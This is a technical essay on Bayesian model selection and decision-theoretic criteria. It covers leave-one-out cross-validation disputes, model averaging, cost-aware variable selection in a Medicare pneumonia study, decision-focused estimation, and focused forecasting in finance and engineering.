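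Yuhong Yang proved in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* (2005) that no penalty can avoid this conflict in regression. The worst-case prediction error of any consistent selection rule shrinks more slowly than the best achievable rate. This is because a consistent rule has to ignore small apparent effects in case they are noise, and some of them are real and useful for prediction. Yang also showed that Bayesian model averaging can't achieve the best rate.

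The theorem concerns the worst case, so it may not worry someone who believes that effects are either zero or large, since BIC could well predict better in that case. The theorem matters more in fields where small effects are common, or where nobody expects any candidate model to be true. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics* (2023), on models for reconstructing evolutionary trees, argues that Bayes factors are inadequate for finding the model that best approximates the truth and recommends leave-one-out cross-validation.

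### The dispute over leave-one-out

*Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* (Gronau and Wagenmakers, 2018) argues that the method never fully supports a simple model, even when the model is true and the data fit it perfectly. One of its examples is a general law, such as "all ravens are black". The equivalent for the cook is a law that no egg is ever rotten, compared with M_1 and its flat prior. Suppose every egg so far has been good.

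The law gives this record a probability of 1, and M_1 gives it 1/(n + 1), so the Bayes factor for the law is n + 1, which grows without limit as n increases. In leave-one-out cross-validation, M_1 predicts each good egg from the others with probability n/(n + 1). The product of these n probabilities approaches 1/e, or about 0.37. Gronau and Wagenmakers turn each model's product into a weight, with the weights adding up to one.

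| Good eggs | Bayes factor for the law | Probability of the law, starting at 50% | Leave-one-out weight of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 19 | 95.0% | 72.6% |
| 100 | 101 | 99.0% | 73.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 99.9% | 73.1% |

The weight never exceeds 73.1%. Gronau and Wagenmakers find the same limit when they test whether a chance is exactly one half and whether a normal mean is exactly zero. For the general law, the limit depends on M_1's prior and ranges from 62% to 99% across the priors they try. With some priors, additional confirming observations reduce the law's weight. They explain that both models are given nearly all the data before predicting, which helps only the model with a parameter to estimate. After that much data, M_1's predictions are almost identical to the law's.

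In *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) reply that the objection assumes a true model is on the list, whereas people usually recommend leave-one-out when none is. An analyst who believes one candidate is true can use the model average as her belief model, which makes the selection consistent. They also reject the weights that Gronau and Wagenmakers used, and would instead account for the uncertainty in the scores or use stacking, which gives the law a weight of 1.

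Vehtari and colleagues' most important point is that the two models end up making the same predictions. They see little difference between reporting that a chance is exactly one half and reporting a flexible model with an estimate very close to one half. In an earlier response, *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Vehtari was surprised that the weights were so far from 50% when the predictions were so similar. Vehtari and colleagues concede that leave-one-out is poor at separating models that perform similarly, which they regard as a consequence of not trusting any model to describe future data.

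In *Rejoinder*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) answer that psychologists build models to test theories, and value predictions mainly as evidence. They are not impressed that stacking gives the law full weight, because it would do so after only two white swans. They give an example in which stacking's weights are badly misleading as evidence. The data are 10 successes in 20 trials, and three models place the chance of success below 25%, between 25% and 75%, and above 75%. Model averaging gives the middle model 99% of the probability, while stacking gives it no weight and splits the weight equally between the other two.

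This happens because leaving out a success leaves 9 successes and 10 failures, so the middle model gives the missing success a probability of 47.9%, while an equal mixture of the outer models gives it 49.8%. The mixture's prediction for the next trial is a sensible 50%, but its weights don't indicate which theory is plausible. Gronau and Wagenmakers acknowledge that the inventors of stacking intended it only for prediction.

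They also deny that model probabilities require a true model. Bayes' theorem only compares the candidates with one another, and one can treat each parameter value as a separate model. Anyone who refuses to put probabilities on false models should therefore refuse to put them on parameters too. The analogy between models and parameters is fair, but misspecification can still cause harm, as the clinic found with its type C patients.

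Much of the disagreement is about utility. Gronau and Wagenmakers are right that a weight stuck at 73% is a poor summary of 1,000 confirming observations if the aim is to establish whether a law holds. But if the aim is to predict the next egg, the models' difference in log score shrinks towards zero, and a method that estimates this difference should not strongly favour either model. For the cook, the choice of model stops mattering after 15 good eggs. The risk of a bad egg under M_1 is then below the 6% at which the saucer becomes worthwhile, so the cook would use the bowl under either model.

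The choice can still matter when a rare failure would do great harm. After 1,000 good eggs, the risk is 1 in 1,002 under M_1. If we average M_1 with the law, starting from equal probabilities, the risk is about 1 in a million. A precaution that costs a ten-thousandth of the possible harm is therefore worth taking under M_1 but not under the average. Vehtari and colleagues generally prefer the larger model for prediction if it has passed its checks, partly because its predictions are more cautious about rare events. Whether that caution is justified depends on whether the decision maker really gave an exact law a 50% chance before seeing any eggs.

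## Why choose one model when several could be averaged?

An analyst who has worked out probabilities for several models can predict with all of them at once, and she has no reason to do otherwise if only the quality of her predictions matters. Let p(ω | D) be her beliefs, whether they come from a model average or from a separate belief model. If she reports M_k's distribution instead, her expected log score falls by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from her beliefs to M_k. That divergence is never negative, so switching can't raise her expected score. Switching can't help under any other proper scoring rule either, because a rule is proper only if reporting one's real beliefs maximises the expected score. The cook, for example, expects a log score of −0.289 from reporting the averaged risk of 8.4%, −0.300 from reporting M_1's 5% and −0.340 from reporting M_2's 20%.

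Anyone who still prefers a single model must care about something besides prediction, and her utility has to include it.

### The case for averaging

If an analyst predicts next month's sales with the best of the three models instead of using their average prediction, 16.25, her expected squared error is 14.1 higher.

Selection also tends to make people overconfident. Draper describes how analysts, until at least the mid-1990s, commonly searched the data for the best model and then drew conclusions as if that model had produced the data. Their 90% prediction intervals typically contained substantially fewer than 90% of new observations. Averaging usually does better because it includes the uncertainty about which model is right. Vehtari and Ojanen go further and see no need for selection when a rich enough model has passed its checks and predicts well.

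Averaging can lose its advantage when there are only a few possible actions. The cook would use the saucer based on either the averaged risk of 8.4% or M_2 alone, so choosing M_2 doesn't reduce the cook's expected utility, although it lowers the expected log score.

Averaging the models' probabilities is also different from averaging their predictions. Suppose the three sales models predict exactly 10, 20 and 21, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and a forecast is worthless unless it is within a quarter of a unit of the truth. The best forecast is then 10, the most probable value, whereas the weighted average of the predictions, 16.25, is certain to be wrong. If the forecast may be off by a whole unit, 20 is better than 10, because it is close enough under two of the models, which have a combined probability of 0.60. In both cases the analyst uses all three models to form her beliefs,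 but she can do no better than report one model's prediction.

The case for averaging seems to conflict with experience. It implies that an analyst should never exclude a variable that costs nothing, since she could always ignore it, yet regressions with many variables and little data often predict badly. Lindley called this the paradox of Bayesian overfitting. Kadane and Dickey partly blame the prior. A flat prior on every coefficient is a reasonable approximation when data are plentiful, but with 25 variables and 30 observations it lets noise determine the predictions. If the analyst expects most effects to be small, the flat prior doesn't express her beliefs, and the argument doesn't apply to it.

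### Putting a price on the model

Kadane and Dickey's other explanation is that analysts leave part of their utility out. With a suitable prior, a larger set of variables can't lower the best achievable expected score, so a preference for fewer variables normally requires some reward for simplicity. The usual way to include one is to subtract the cost of using the model:

ū(M_k) = (expected predictive utility of M_k) − C(M_k)

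Both terms have to be in the same units. Suppose three models use ten, five and two measurements, and their expected prediction losses are 30, 34 and 45.

| Measurements | Prediction loss | Total loss at 2 units per measurement | Total loss at 0.5 units per measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 50 | 35 |
| 5 | 34 | 44 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 45 | 49 | 46 |

Taking five measurements is best when each costs 2 units, and taking ten is best when each costs 0.5. Five is best at any price between 0.8 and about 3.7, so the analyst doesn't need to know the price precisely.

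This is a useful check on projection, where analysts often look for the smallest model that predicts nearly as well as the reference model. If "nearly" means within 5 units of the best loss, the analyst will choose five measurements at either price, even though she should keep all ten when the price is 0.5 units.

Vehtari and Ojanen give easier computation and communication as further reasons to simplify. The value of computing time is fairly easy to estimate. An average over a thousand models may take a thousand times as long to run as one of them, which hardly matters for a monthly forecast but could make the average useless for approving card payments.

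The value of easy communication is harder to quantify, but some of it comes from better decisions. Suppose doctors who ignore the model have an expected loss of 60. If they ignore the ten-measurement model a quarter of the time because they can't understand it, its expected loss rises from 30 to 37.5. The five-measurement model, with a loss of 34, is then better even if measurements are free, provided that doctors always use it.

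Sometimes a rule requires the analyst to choose one model, as when a regulator accepts only a single published formula. Clyde and George handle this by restricting her available actions to choosing one of the candidates, without changing her beliefs or her utility. The restriction lowers her expected utility, by 14.1 units of squared error in the sales forecast. Such a rule may still allow averaging when the candidates are linear regressions, because their average prediction is itself a linear equation, whose coefficients are averages of theirs.

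Kadane and Dickey suggest that, if economists are coherent, their use of simple models could mean that they value simplicity. This seems too generous a defence of any particular model. An economist may use a simple equation out of habit, and we could explain any choice by inventing a large enough reward for it.

### Lindley's rule and the purpose of a prediction

Lindley's 1968 paper on regression put the cost of measuring each variable into the utility. As Kadane and Dickey restate it, the expected squared error of a prediction has three parts: random noise, uncertainty about the coefficients, and the error from leaving variables out. Lindley takes beliefs from the model with every variable in it, so the first two parts are the same whichever variables the analyst decides to measure. If she leaves out one variable, the third part is

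b² × v

where b is the variable's expected coefficient and v is the variance that remains in it once the other variables are known. She should measure the variable if b²v is greater than its cost.

For example, suppose a variable has a coefficient of 3 and a variance of 1, and measuring it costs 2 units. If it is unrelated to the other variables, leaving it out adds 9 to the expected loss, so it is worth measuring. If the others already account for 90% of its variance, leaving it out adds only 0.9, so it isn't worth measuring, even though its coefficient is still 3.

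The analyst has to compare whole sets of variables rather than apply the rule to each variable separately and drop every one that fails. Two measurements that nearly duplicate each other may both look unnecessary, since each is easy to predict from the other, but dropping both could be a serious mistake. The number of possible sets doubles with each variable she considers.

Clyde and George point out that this approach needs no prior probabilities for the candidate models. They also report that Brown, Fearn and Vannucci extended it in 1999 to regressions that predict several outcomes at once. In that setting, a measurement could be worth its cost because it slightly improves the prediction of each outcome.

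Kadane and Dickey add a utility that depends on how exact a prediction needs to be. It is highest for a perfect prediction and falls off on either side, quickly for someone who needs precision and slowly for someone who only wants to be roughly right. If τ measures this tolerance and V_k is the expected variance of the outcome given M_k's variables, then approximately

ū(M_k) ∝ R_k / √(τ² + V_k)

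where R_k is larger for simpler models. Suppose V_k is 1 for a complicated model and 1.21 for a simple one, and simplicity is worth a 5% bonus. With τ close to zero, the simple model's predictions are worth 9% less, so the bonus is too small and the complicated model is better. With τ = 2, they are worth only 2% less, and the simple model is better.

### Choosing what to measure in hospital patients

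Draper and Fouskakis (2000), in *A Case Study of Stochastic Optimization in Health Policy*, applied this kind of reasoning to the search for substandard hospitals. Fouskakis's doctoral thesis, *Stochastic optimisation methods for cost-effective quality assessment in health* (2001), gives a fuller account. In 1983 the US government began paying hospitals a fixed price for each episode of care under Medicare, which raised fears that they would undertreat patients. The Rand Corporation, a research organisation, studied the effects by collecting detailed medical records. Its data on 2,532 elderly patients with pneumonia included 83 indicators of how sick they were on admission. About 16% of these patients died within 30 days.

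Rand reduced the 83 indicators to 14 by starting with all of them and removing the least useful for predicting death. The selection ignored the time a nurse needs to find each indicator in a patient's records, which ranged from half a minute to ten minutes, or 17 cents to $3.33 at $20 an hour. Collecting all 14 takes 31 minutes per patient and costs $10.33.

Fouskakis measured both costs and predictions in dollars. Each model predicts whether a patient will die, and earns or loses the following amounts.

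| | Model predicts death | Model predicts survival |
|---|---|---|
| Patient dies | +$34.80 | −$139.20 |
| Patient survives | −$69.60 | +$8.70 |

The first figure set was the cost of wrongly suspecting a good hospital. Such a hospital would typically have many patients who survived although the model predicted that they would die. Investigating it in detail would cost about $5,000, or about $69.60 for each of the 71.8 pneumonia patients a hospital had in an average year. American and British health experts then judged the other amounts relative to this one, and thought that overlooking a bad hospital was about twice as harmful as wrongly suspecting a good one.

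The step from hospitals to patients is the weakest part of this utility, and Fouskakis calls it only a rough correspondence. The utility penalises every wrong prediction for an individual patient, but regulators would compare a hospital's death rate with the rate expected for its patients, so those errors could partly cancel out.

To estimate a model's expected utility, Fouskakis fitted it to a random two thirds of the patients and predicted deaths among the rest. He added up the rewards and penalties, subtracted the cost of the data, and averaged the result over many random splits. The model predicted death when a patient's estimated risk was above a cutoff. He chose the cutoff, usually around 40%, to give the highest utility.

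Rand's 14 variables have 16,384 possible subsets. Fouskakis evaluated every one on 500 splits, which took 38 days of computing. The best subset had four variables: a blood pressure score, blood urea nitrogen (a measure of kidney function), a coma score and shortness of breath. They cost $1.83 per patient to collect, and the model's expected utility was −$7.89 per patient. Predicting that everybody will survive requires no data and loses about $15 per patient. Rand's full scale was slightly worse than using no sickness indicators, and the best subsets, with four to seven variables, saved almost $8 per patient compared with the full scale.

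The best single predictor of death was the total APACHE II score, a 36-point summary of a patient's condition, but it took ten minutes to collect and appeared in none of the 20 best subsets. Blood urea nitrogen and the coma score predicted death almost as well and took far less time to collect. Adding up the variables' collection times may slightly overstate the time saved, because one component of the total score measures coma. A nurse who has worked out the total may already have collected much of the information needed for the coma score.

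With all 83 variables there are about 10²⁵ subsets, far too many to check. Fouskakis compared three methods of searching among them:

- simulated annealing, which changes a subset a little at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck;
- tabu search, which forbids recent changes from being reversed;
- a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of good subsets into new ones.

He ran each for a week, then re-evaluated the 3,000 most promising subsets on 500 splits. The genetic algorithm had found 81% of them, and simulated annealing had found just one. The best subset had seven variables and an expected utility of −$7.47, only about 40 cents better than the best four from Rand's list. The 100 best subsets had appeared more than a dollar better on average during the search than on re-evaluation, because he had tested each on no more than five splits and some had been lucky.

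Fouskakis also checked whether the results for 14 variables depended on the dollar figures. After he doubled all the rewards and penalties, 14 of the 20 best subsets were still in the top 20, and after he doubled the costs of the variables, 18 were. This suggests that the results are fairly stable when the overall balance between accuracy and cost changes. But in both checks he kept the ratios between the rewards and penalties the same, and those ratios came from the experts' judgement.

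### Putting the costs into the prior instead

Fouskakis, Ntzoufras and Draper (2009), in *Bayesian variable selection using cost-adjusted BIC*, analysed the same patients without a dollar value for predictions. They gave models with expensive variables a lower prior probability, which leads approximately to choosing the model with the smallest value of

−2 log p(D | θ̂_k, M_k) + (C_k / c_0) log n

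Here C_k is the total cost of the model's variables and c_0 is the cost of the cheapest variable available. This is BIC with costs in place of the number of parameters, so a variable that costs three times as much as the cheapest one counts as three variables.

They compared the result with a model chosen by ignoring costs, and with the model that Fouskakis and Draper (2008) chose by expected utility in *Comparing Stochastic Optimization Methods for Variable Selection in Binary Outcome Prediction*. The log scores in the table come from leave-one-out cross-validation.

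| Method | Variables chosen from 83 | Minutes per patient | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring costs | 13 | 22.5 | −0.312 |
| Cost-adjusted BIC | 10 | 7.5 | −0.327 |
| Expected utility | 7 | 6.5 | −0.336 |

The first two models share seven variables, including age, temperature and blood urea nitrogen. Taking collection time into account removed a summary of the patient's other illnesses, which took 7.5 minutes to collect, and the coma score, which took 2.5. It added variables that took half a minute, such as whether the patient was confused on the first day.

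Fouskakis and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, at about 5%. The loss looks larger when we compare the models with a forecast that gives every patient a 16% risk, which would score about −0.440. Cost-adjusted BIC keeps 88% of the improvement over that forecast, and expected utility keeps 81%. But both take only about a third of the nurse's time, and Fouskakis and colleagues note that the money saved could pay for a larger sample of patients or hospitals.

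They prefer their method partly because patients, doctors, hospitals and government agencies may not agree on a utility, and the earlier study had taken only one point of view. But the formula also sets a trade-off between accuracy and collection time, and none of those groups chose it. With 2,532 patients, a variable has to raise twice the log-likelihood by 7.8 for each half-minute a nurse spends collecting it. Adding a candidate variable that took only 15 seconds to collect would halve c_0 and double the penalty for every other variable, even though those variables would take no longer to collect and be no less useful than before. It is also odd to treat collection time as a reason for doubting a model, since the time it takes to look up a test result is not evidence about whether the result predicts death. An analyst who puts costs in the utility can change them without changing her beliefs.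 As hospitals move to electronic records, for instance, she can lower the cost of looking up test results, and larger models may become worthwhile.

Averaging remains an option in this study because the best model under cost-adjusted BIC has a posterior probability of only about 15%, and eight others have probabilities above 3%. *Comparing Variable Selection and Model Averaging Methods for Logistic Regression* (Sekulovski, Bartoš and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches for the type of regression used here, but the analyst also has to consider the cost of the extra data. Averaging all nine models would require 13 variables instead of 10, which adds two minutes, or about 67 cents, per patient. This added cost is more than the gain from searching all 83 variables instead of Rand's 14.

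She can, however, average over the models that use only the ten variables she is already collecting, without taking further measurements. Kadane and Dickey similarly describe their problem as choosing which variables a prediction may use rather than choosing between probability models. The cost of measurement is a good reason to collect fewer variables, but a hospital that wants a single model for the variables it collects needs another reason, such as needing a formula its doctors can follow.

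## Does fitting the criterion to the decision change which model wins?

With enough data, a correct model leads to the right action whatever the utility. Its predictive distribution approaches the true distribution of ω, so the action with the highest expected utility under the model is actually the best one. A hospital with such a model of demand could use it to decide how many beds to prepare, how many nurses to employ and how much medicine to stock. The hospital would gain nothing from using a different criterion for each decision, because no other model would have a better expected score under any proper scoring rule.

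The criterion can matter when every candidate is wrong, because each may be wrong about something different. It can also matter when data are scarce, even if the candidates are correct. The cook's M_2 is correct whenever M_1 is, since it allows fresh and old eggs to have the same risk. But after 18 eggs, the better choice between them still depended on how much utility the cook would lose by washing a saucer.

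Much of the evidence on how much this matters comes from research on fitting parameters. Each parameter value makes its own predictions, so we can treat fitting as choosing among a very large number of models.

### Estimating first or fitting to the decision

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compared three ways of using data to choose an action. Here a_θ denotes the action that would be best if θ were the true parameter value.

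- Estimating first means choosing the θ that makes the data most probable, argmax_θ Σ_i log p(y_i | θ), and then taking the action a_θ.
- Fitting to the decision means choosing the θ whose action would have done best on the data, argmax_θ Σ_i u(a_θ, y_i), and then taking that action.
- Using no model means choosing the action that would have done best on the data, argmax_a Σ_i u(a, y_i).

They judged each method by its regret, the expected utility lost by not taking the best action.

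The hospital's bed problem, in which the best choice is the 90th percentile of demand, shows how the methods differ. Suppose the hospital models weekly demand as normal with an unknown mean θ and a standard deviation of 10. If it estimates first, it averages past demand and adds 12.8 beds. If it fits to the decision, it picks the θ for which preparing θ + 12.8 beds would have cost the least in past weeks, which means it prepares for the 90th percentile of recorded demand. It would get the same number by choosing the number of beds directly from past demand, without a model, because every number of beds corresponds to some θ.

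The table shows approximate regret after 50 weeks, in empty beds. The last column is for a hospital that also estimates the standard deviation instead of fixing it at 10.

| True standard deviation | Estimating the mean first | Fitting to the decision | Estimating the mean and standard deviation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 9.92 | 1.03 | 0.64 |

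If the model is correct, fitting to the decision nearly triples the regret. An average uses every week's demand in full, while the 90th percentile depends mainly on the busiest weeks, so the percentile's variance is about 2.9 times the average's.

If the true standard deviation is 20, a hospital that estimates only the mean chooses 113 beds, as before, instead of 126. Fitting the model to the decision gives the correct 126 beds, but it does so by setting the mean, θ, to about 113. Average demand is actually 100, so the hospital could not use the fitted model to forecast its annual workload.

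In every row, estimating the standard deviation as well does better than fitting to the decision, because demand in this example is normal and adding this parameter makes the model correct. When tailoring helps a lot, it may be worth finding out what is wrong with the model before adopting a tailored criterion.

Elmachtoub and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the model is correct and the sample is large, estimating first is the least likely of the three methods to exceed any given level of regret. Fitting to the decision comes next, and using no model does no better than that. The proof relies on a standard result that, in large samples, no well-behaved estimator varies less than the one that makes the data most probable. It also requires independent observations, an expected utility that changes smoothly with the action, and a single best action and parameter value.

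If the model is wrong, the order reverses. The regret from using no model approaches zero as the sample grows, while the other methods approach limits that satisfy

κ_estimate ≥ κ_decision ≥ 0

These limits can be equal, so a wrong model does not always justify tailoring. If a missing bed cost the same as an empty one, the hospital should prepare for the median demand, which equals the mean under any normal distribution. The model that fixes the standard deviation at 10 would then lead to the right number of beds even if the true value were 20. Fitting to the decision would replace the average of past demand with its median, which is noisier, and raise the regret by 57%.

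### How wrong the model has to be

Nearly every model is at least slightly wrong, so analysts need to know how large an error makes tailoring worthwhile. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, split the regret into parts that shrink at different rates as the sample size n grows:

regret from estimating first ≈ κ_estimate + A/√n + B_estimate/n

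regret from fitting to the decision ≈ κ_decision + B_decision/n

Here A and the two B terms are random because they depend on the sample. A appears because estimating first can lead to an action slightly worse than the best one. At 113 beds, for example, adding beds would still lower the hospital's expected cost, so a small sampling error in either direction changes that cost noticeably. Near the best number of beds, the same error would hardly change it.

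The κ and A terms never favour estimating first. The B terms do favour it when the model is correct and, under the paper's conditions, when it is nearly correct. The better method therefore depends on whether the sample is large enough for the model's error to outweigh the noise.

Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, let the model's error shrink in proportion to 1/n^α as the sample size n grows. If α is above 1/2, the error becomes small compared with the sampling noise, and estimating first has the lowest regret. If α is below 1/2, using no model is best and estimating first is worst. At exactly 1/2, the error and the noise are of similar size, and no method always wins. In that case, estimating first has the most bias and the least variance, using no model has the least bias and the most variance, and fitting to the decision is in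 between on both.

The hospital's figures follow this pattern. With 50 weeks of data, estimating only the mean has the lower regret until the true standard deviation reaches about 11.6. With 200 weeks, the limit is about 10.8, so four times as much data halves how far the assumed standard deviation can be from the true one before estimating only the mean stops being the better choice.

Lan and colleagues also find that some errors have a negligible effect on the decision compared with the noise. One example is a small error that the model can reproduce by adjusting its parameters.

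The 2023 paper tested the theory on simulated data. In one experiment, a shop orders five products, and running out of a unit costs five times as much as having one left over. Demand for product j has a mean of 3j and a standard deviation of 1. The wrong model gives the five products standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and has a single parameter that sets all the means. If the shop estimates the model first, it therefore orders about 7.8 units of the first product instead of 4.0. Fitting to the decision can reduce that order by lowering the parameter, but this cuts the order for the fifth product by five times as much. Setting each order separately, without a model, avoids the problem.

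With samples of 10 to 50, estimating first was best when the model was correct and worst when it was wrong. The order gradually switched as the assumed standard deviations approached the true ones. Results for investment portfolios were similar.

The design of these experiments favors tailoring, because the researchers gave the model the wrong spread of demand, which directly affects how much to order, and did not let the data correct it. But Elmachtoub and colleagues also note that the case for estimating first has a limit, because a correct model may need so many parameters that a smaller, wrong model does better on a limited sample.

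### Choosing engineering models

In structural monitoring, engineers use sensors to track the condition of structures such as bridges and ships. *Bayesian decision-theoretic model selection for monitored systems* (Kamariotis and Chatzi, 2023) compares two models of a laboratory rig in which a small mass vibrates inside a much heavier frame. A hammer strikes the frame, and sensors record the force of the blow and the acceleration of both parts. M_1 represents only the small mass and has three uncertain parameters, while M_2 represents both parts and has six.

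M_1 has a higher expected utility than M_2 (0.852 versus 0.684) for reproducing how strongly the small mass vibrates at each frequency, and it also takes less computation to run. For describing which frequencies the system vibrates at, Kamariotis and Chatzi prefer M_2 because the recording has two peaks and M_1 can produce only one. They argue for this preference without calculating an expected utility.

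The winner changes with the purpose, but the information available to the models changes too. In the first comparison, M_1 used the measured motion of the frame as an input, which already contained the frame's peak. M_2 had to predict that peak from the hammer blow. In the second comparison, the only measurement was the acceleration of the small mass. Kamariotis and Chatzi also measured precision on the same data they used for fitting, which is weak evidence of precision on new data. Neither purpose is a maintenance decision, such as whether to replace a part.

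Silionis and Anyfantis (2024), in *On decision-theoretic model assessment for structural deterioration monitoring*, come closer to one. They loaded a steel bar in salt water for about 20 hours, applied an electric potential to speed up corrosion, and measured the strain with a single gauge. Their candidate models ranged from a one-line formula for a bending beam to detailed computer models of the bar. They scored each model on how well it explained the strain and estimated the probability that the bar would fail.

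When Silionis and Anyfantis used the models to infer how much metal the bar had lost, every model explained the strain almost perfectly, so this score could not separate them. The models all did considerably worse on the probability of failure, where the detailed ones were only modestly better than the formula. Silionis and Anyfantis conclude that the formula could still be the best choice if computing costs are important enough. The tailored score was therefore useful as a warning about relying on the models to judge safety, but it was only a weak reason to prefer one of them. In the pneumonia study, by contrast, taking costs into account greatly changed which measurements to collect.

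Silionis and Anyfantis had no record of actual failures, so they compared each model's failure probability P_k with P_ref, the estimate from a reference model that they had built after scanning the corroded bar. Their utility is

u = 1 − |log₁₀ P_ref − log₁₀ P_k| / max(|log₁₀ P_ref|, |log₁₀ P_k|)

Suppose the reference probability is 1 in 1,000. A model that gives 1 in 100,000 understates the risk by a factor of 100 and has a utility of 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. A model that gives 1 in 10 overstates it by the same factor and has a utility of 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The formula therefore penalises the false alarm more heavily, although missing a real danger is usually much worse. A utility based on the costs of repairs and failures would avoid this.

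The researchers also forecast the corrosion, using strain data from minutes 200 to 800 to predict the rest of the test. They tried two curves for the loss of metal over time, one of which levels off. When fitted, that curve tended to level off within the early data, and its forecasts were poor. An ordinary check against the later strain data would have shown this without any reference to failure. The relative utilities of the structural models were much the same as in the earlier task.

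### Forecast error and profit

Finance seems a good place to test whether more accurate forecasts are more useful, because people trade on forecasts and can measure the profits. In 1991, Gordon Leitch and Ernest Tanner asked why firms buy professional interest-rate forecasts that are often no more accurate than naive ones. They found that the profits from trading on the forecasts had little relation to conventional measures of error, and were more closely related to whether the forecasts got the direction of the change right.

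Squared error and trading profit can favor different forecasts. Suppose one forecaster predicts that an interest rate will rise by 3 percentage points, another predicts that it will fall by 0.2, and it rises by 1. The second forecast has the smaller squared error, 1.44 against 4. But a trader who followed it and bet on a fall would lose money, while one who followed the first and bet on a rise would make money.

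Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2019), in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, build the user's idea of accuracy into the fitting of a model. They replace the probability of the data in Bayes' theorem with a function of the model's total score:

p_w(θ | D) ∝ exp[w Σ_t S(p_θ, y_t)] × p(θ)

Here S(p_θ, y_t) is the score for predicting y_t from earlier observations, and w sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. With the log score and w = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. With another score, the posterior concentrates on the parameter values that predict best by that score.

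*Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (2020) examines when matching the score to the problem gives a strict advantage with a misspecified model. If the model is correct, different proper scores lead to the same forecast in large samples, so matching cannot help.

Loaiza-Maya and colleagues first try their method on simulated returns that are skewed and have changing volatility. Their model assumes that each day's return is normally distributed, with a variance that depends on the previous day's return. They fit it with the log score and with two scores that reward accuracy in the lowest or highest tenth of returns. The table gives average scores for 2,000 new observations, and higher is better.

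| Score used for fitting | Log score | Lower-tail score | Upper-tail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −1.361 | −0.409 | −0.275 |
| Lower tail | −1.442 | −0.394 | −0.383 |
| Upper tail | −3.007 | −1.416 | −0.240 |

Each fit is best by the score used to produce it, but the improvements are small compared with the possible losses. Fitting to the upper tail gains 0.035 there and loses 1.007 in the lower tail. If a point of score is worth the same in both tails, an investor should prefer this fit to the ordinary one only if she is at least 97% sure that the upper tail is the one that matters. An investor who might later bet against the same asset would be better off with the ordinary fit.

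In further simulations with more flexible models, fitting to a score almost always gave the best results by that score. The size of the gain depended on the score and on how the model was wrong. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues then applied the method to daily returns on a US dollar index and the S&P 500, and accuracy improved in nearly all cases.

They also used the models to forecast value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated small share of days. With the tail-focused fits, the actual share was closer to the stated one in every case. This matters to a bank that uses such forecasts to set its reserves, but it is still a measure of accuracy. *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (2022), a review, calls the approach "loss-based" prediction and specifies that a proper scoring rule measures the loss. An investor would still need to check whether the improvement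 leads to better trades.

In *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis* (2022), Emily Tallman and Mike West start with a weighted mixture of models, each of which recommends an action. They then shift the mixture towards models and outcomes for which the recommended actions score well, using portfolio choice as one of their examples. This directly addresses the problem that accurate models can give poor advice. The risk is wishful thinking, because the method assigns an outcome more probability when the recommended action would do well in it, so results on new data are especially important.

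### The choice of examples

The researchers who proposed these tailored methods mostly chose their own test problems, and they would naturally look for problems where tailoring matters. The experiments show convincingly that the winning model can change, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would change in ordinary work.

The best evidence on that comes from another test by Loaiza-Maya and colleagues, who used the 23,000 annual series from the M4 forecasting competition. They took an established model that had ranked highly in the competition and fitted it to one of the competition's scores, which rewards narrow prediction intervals and penalises those that miss the outcome. The tailored fit almost always beat the ordinary fit. In many cases, it also beat the four methods that had previously ranked best. The researchers did not pick these series to suit their method, and the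 test covers far more cases than the other studies. But it uses only one score, and no actual decisions depended on the forecasts.

Before tailoring a criterion, an analyst with a particular decision to make can check whether her candidate models lead to different actions. If they lead to the same action, as the clinic's two models do at most thresholds, a tailored criterion cannot improve the decision.

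## How well can expected utility be estimated from limited data?

An analyst who scores models on observed outcomes, instead of using a belief model, gets only an estimate of their expected utility. If she scores a model on the same data she used to fit it, the estimate will usually be too favourable, because the fit partly reflects chance features of that sample.

Suppose the clinic, with c = 0.2, starts seeing a fourth type of patient, D, and 20% of them are sick. The expected loss is 0.16 whether or not the clinic treats them. The clinic has records of ten such patients. It estimates the risk as the share of the ten who were sick, and treats future type D patients if the estimate is above 0.2. This rule always picks a policy that minimizes the loss on those ten patients. Averaged over the samples the clinic might have drawn, the chosen policy's loss on the ten recorded patients is only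 0.112 per patient, although its expected loss for the next patient is 0.16.

### Test sets and cross-validation

A test set of held-out patients removes this bias. Those patients have no influence on the policy, so their loss is 0.16 on average.

Cross-validation uses every record for both fitting and testing. Analysts often divide the data into ten groups and leave out one group at a time, which takes fewer fits than leaving out single observations. For any utility, the leave-one-out estimate is

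û(M_k) = (1/n) Σ_i u_{k,i}, where u_{k,i} = u(â_k(D_{−i}), y_i)

Here D_{−i} is the data without y_i, and â_k(D_{−i}) is the action the analyst would choose using M_k fitted to D_{−i}. Each fit uses slightly less data than the final one, so the estimate tends to be a little too low, especially with few groups. Analysts can correct for this but rarely do, because the bias is usually small and the correction adds noise.

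Fitting a model n times can be slow. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) describes a common shortcut for observations that are independent given the parameters. The analyst fits the model once, takes draws θ⁽ˢ⁾ from its posterior, and weights each draw in proportion to 1/p(y_i | θ⁽ˢ⁾, M_k), which cancels the effect of y_i on the posterior. The analyst can then use the weighted draws to choose an action and score it under any utility. The shortcut becomes unreliable if a few draws get nearly all the weight, which tends to happen when y_i is unusual.

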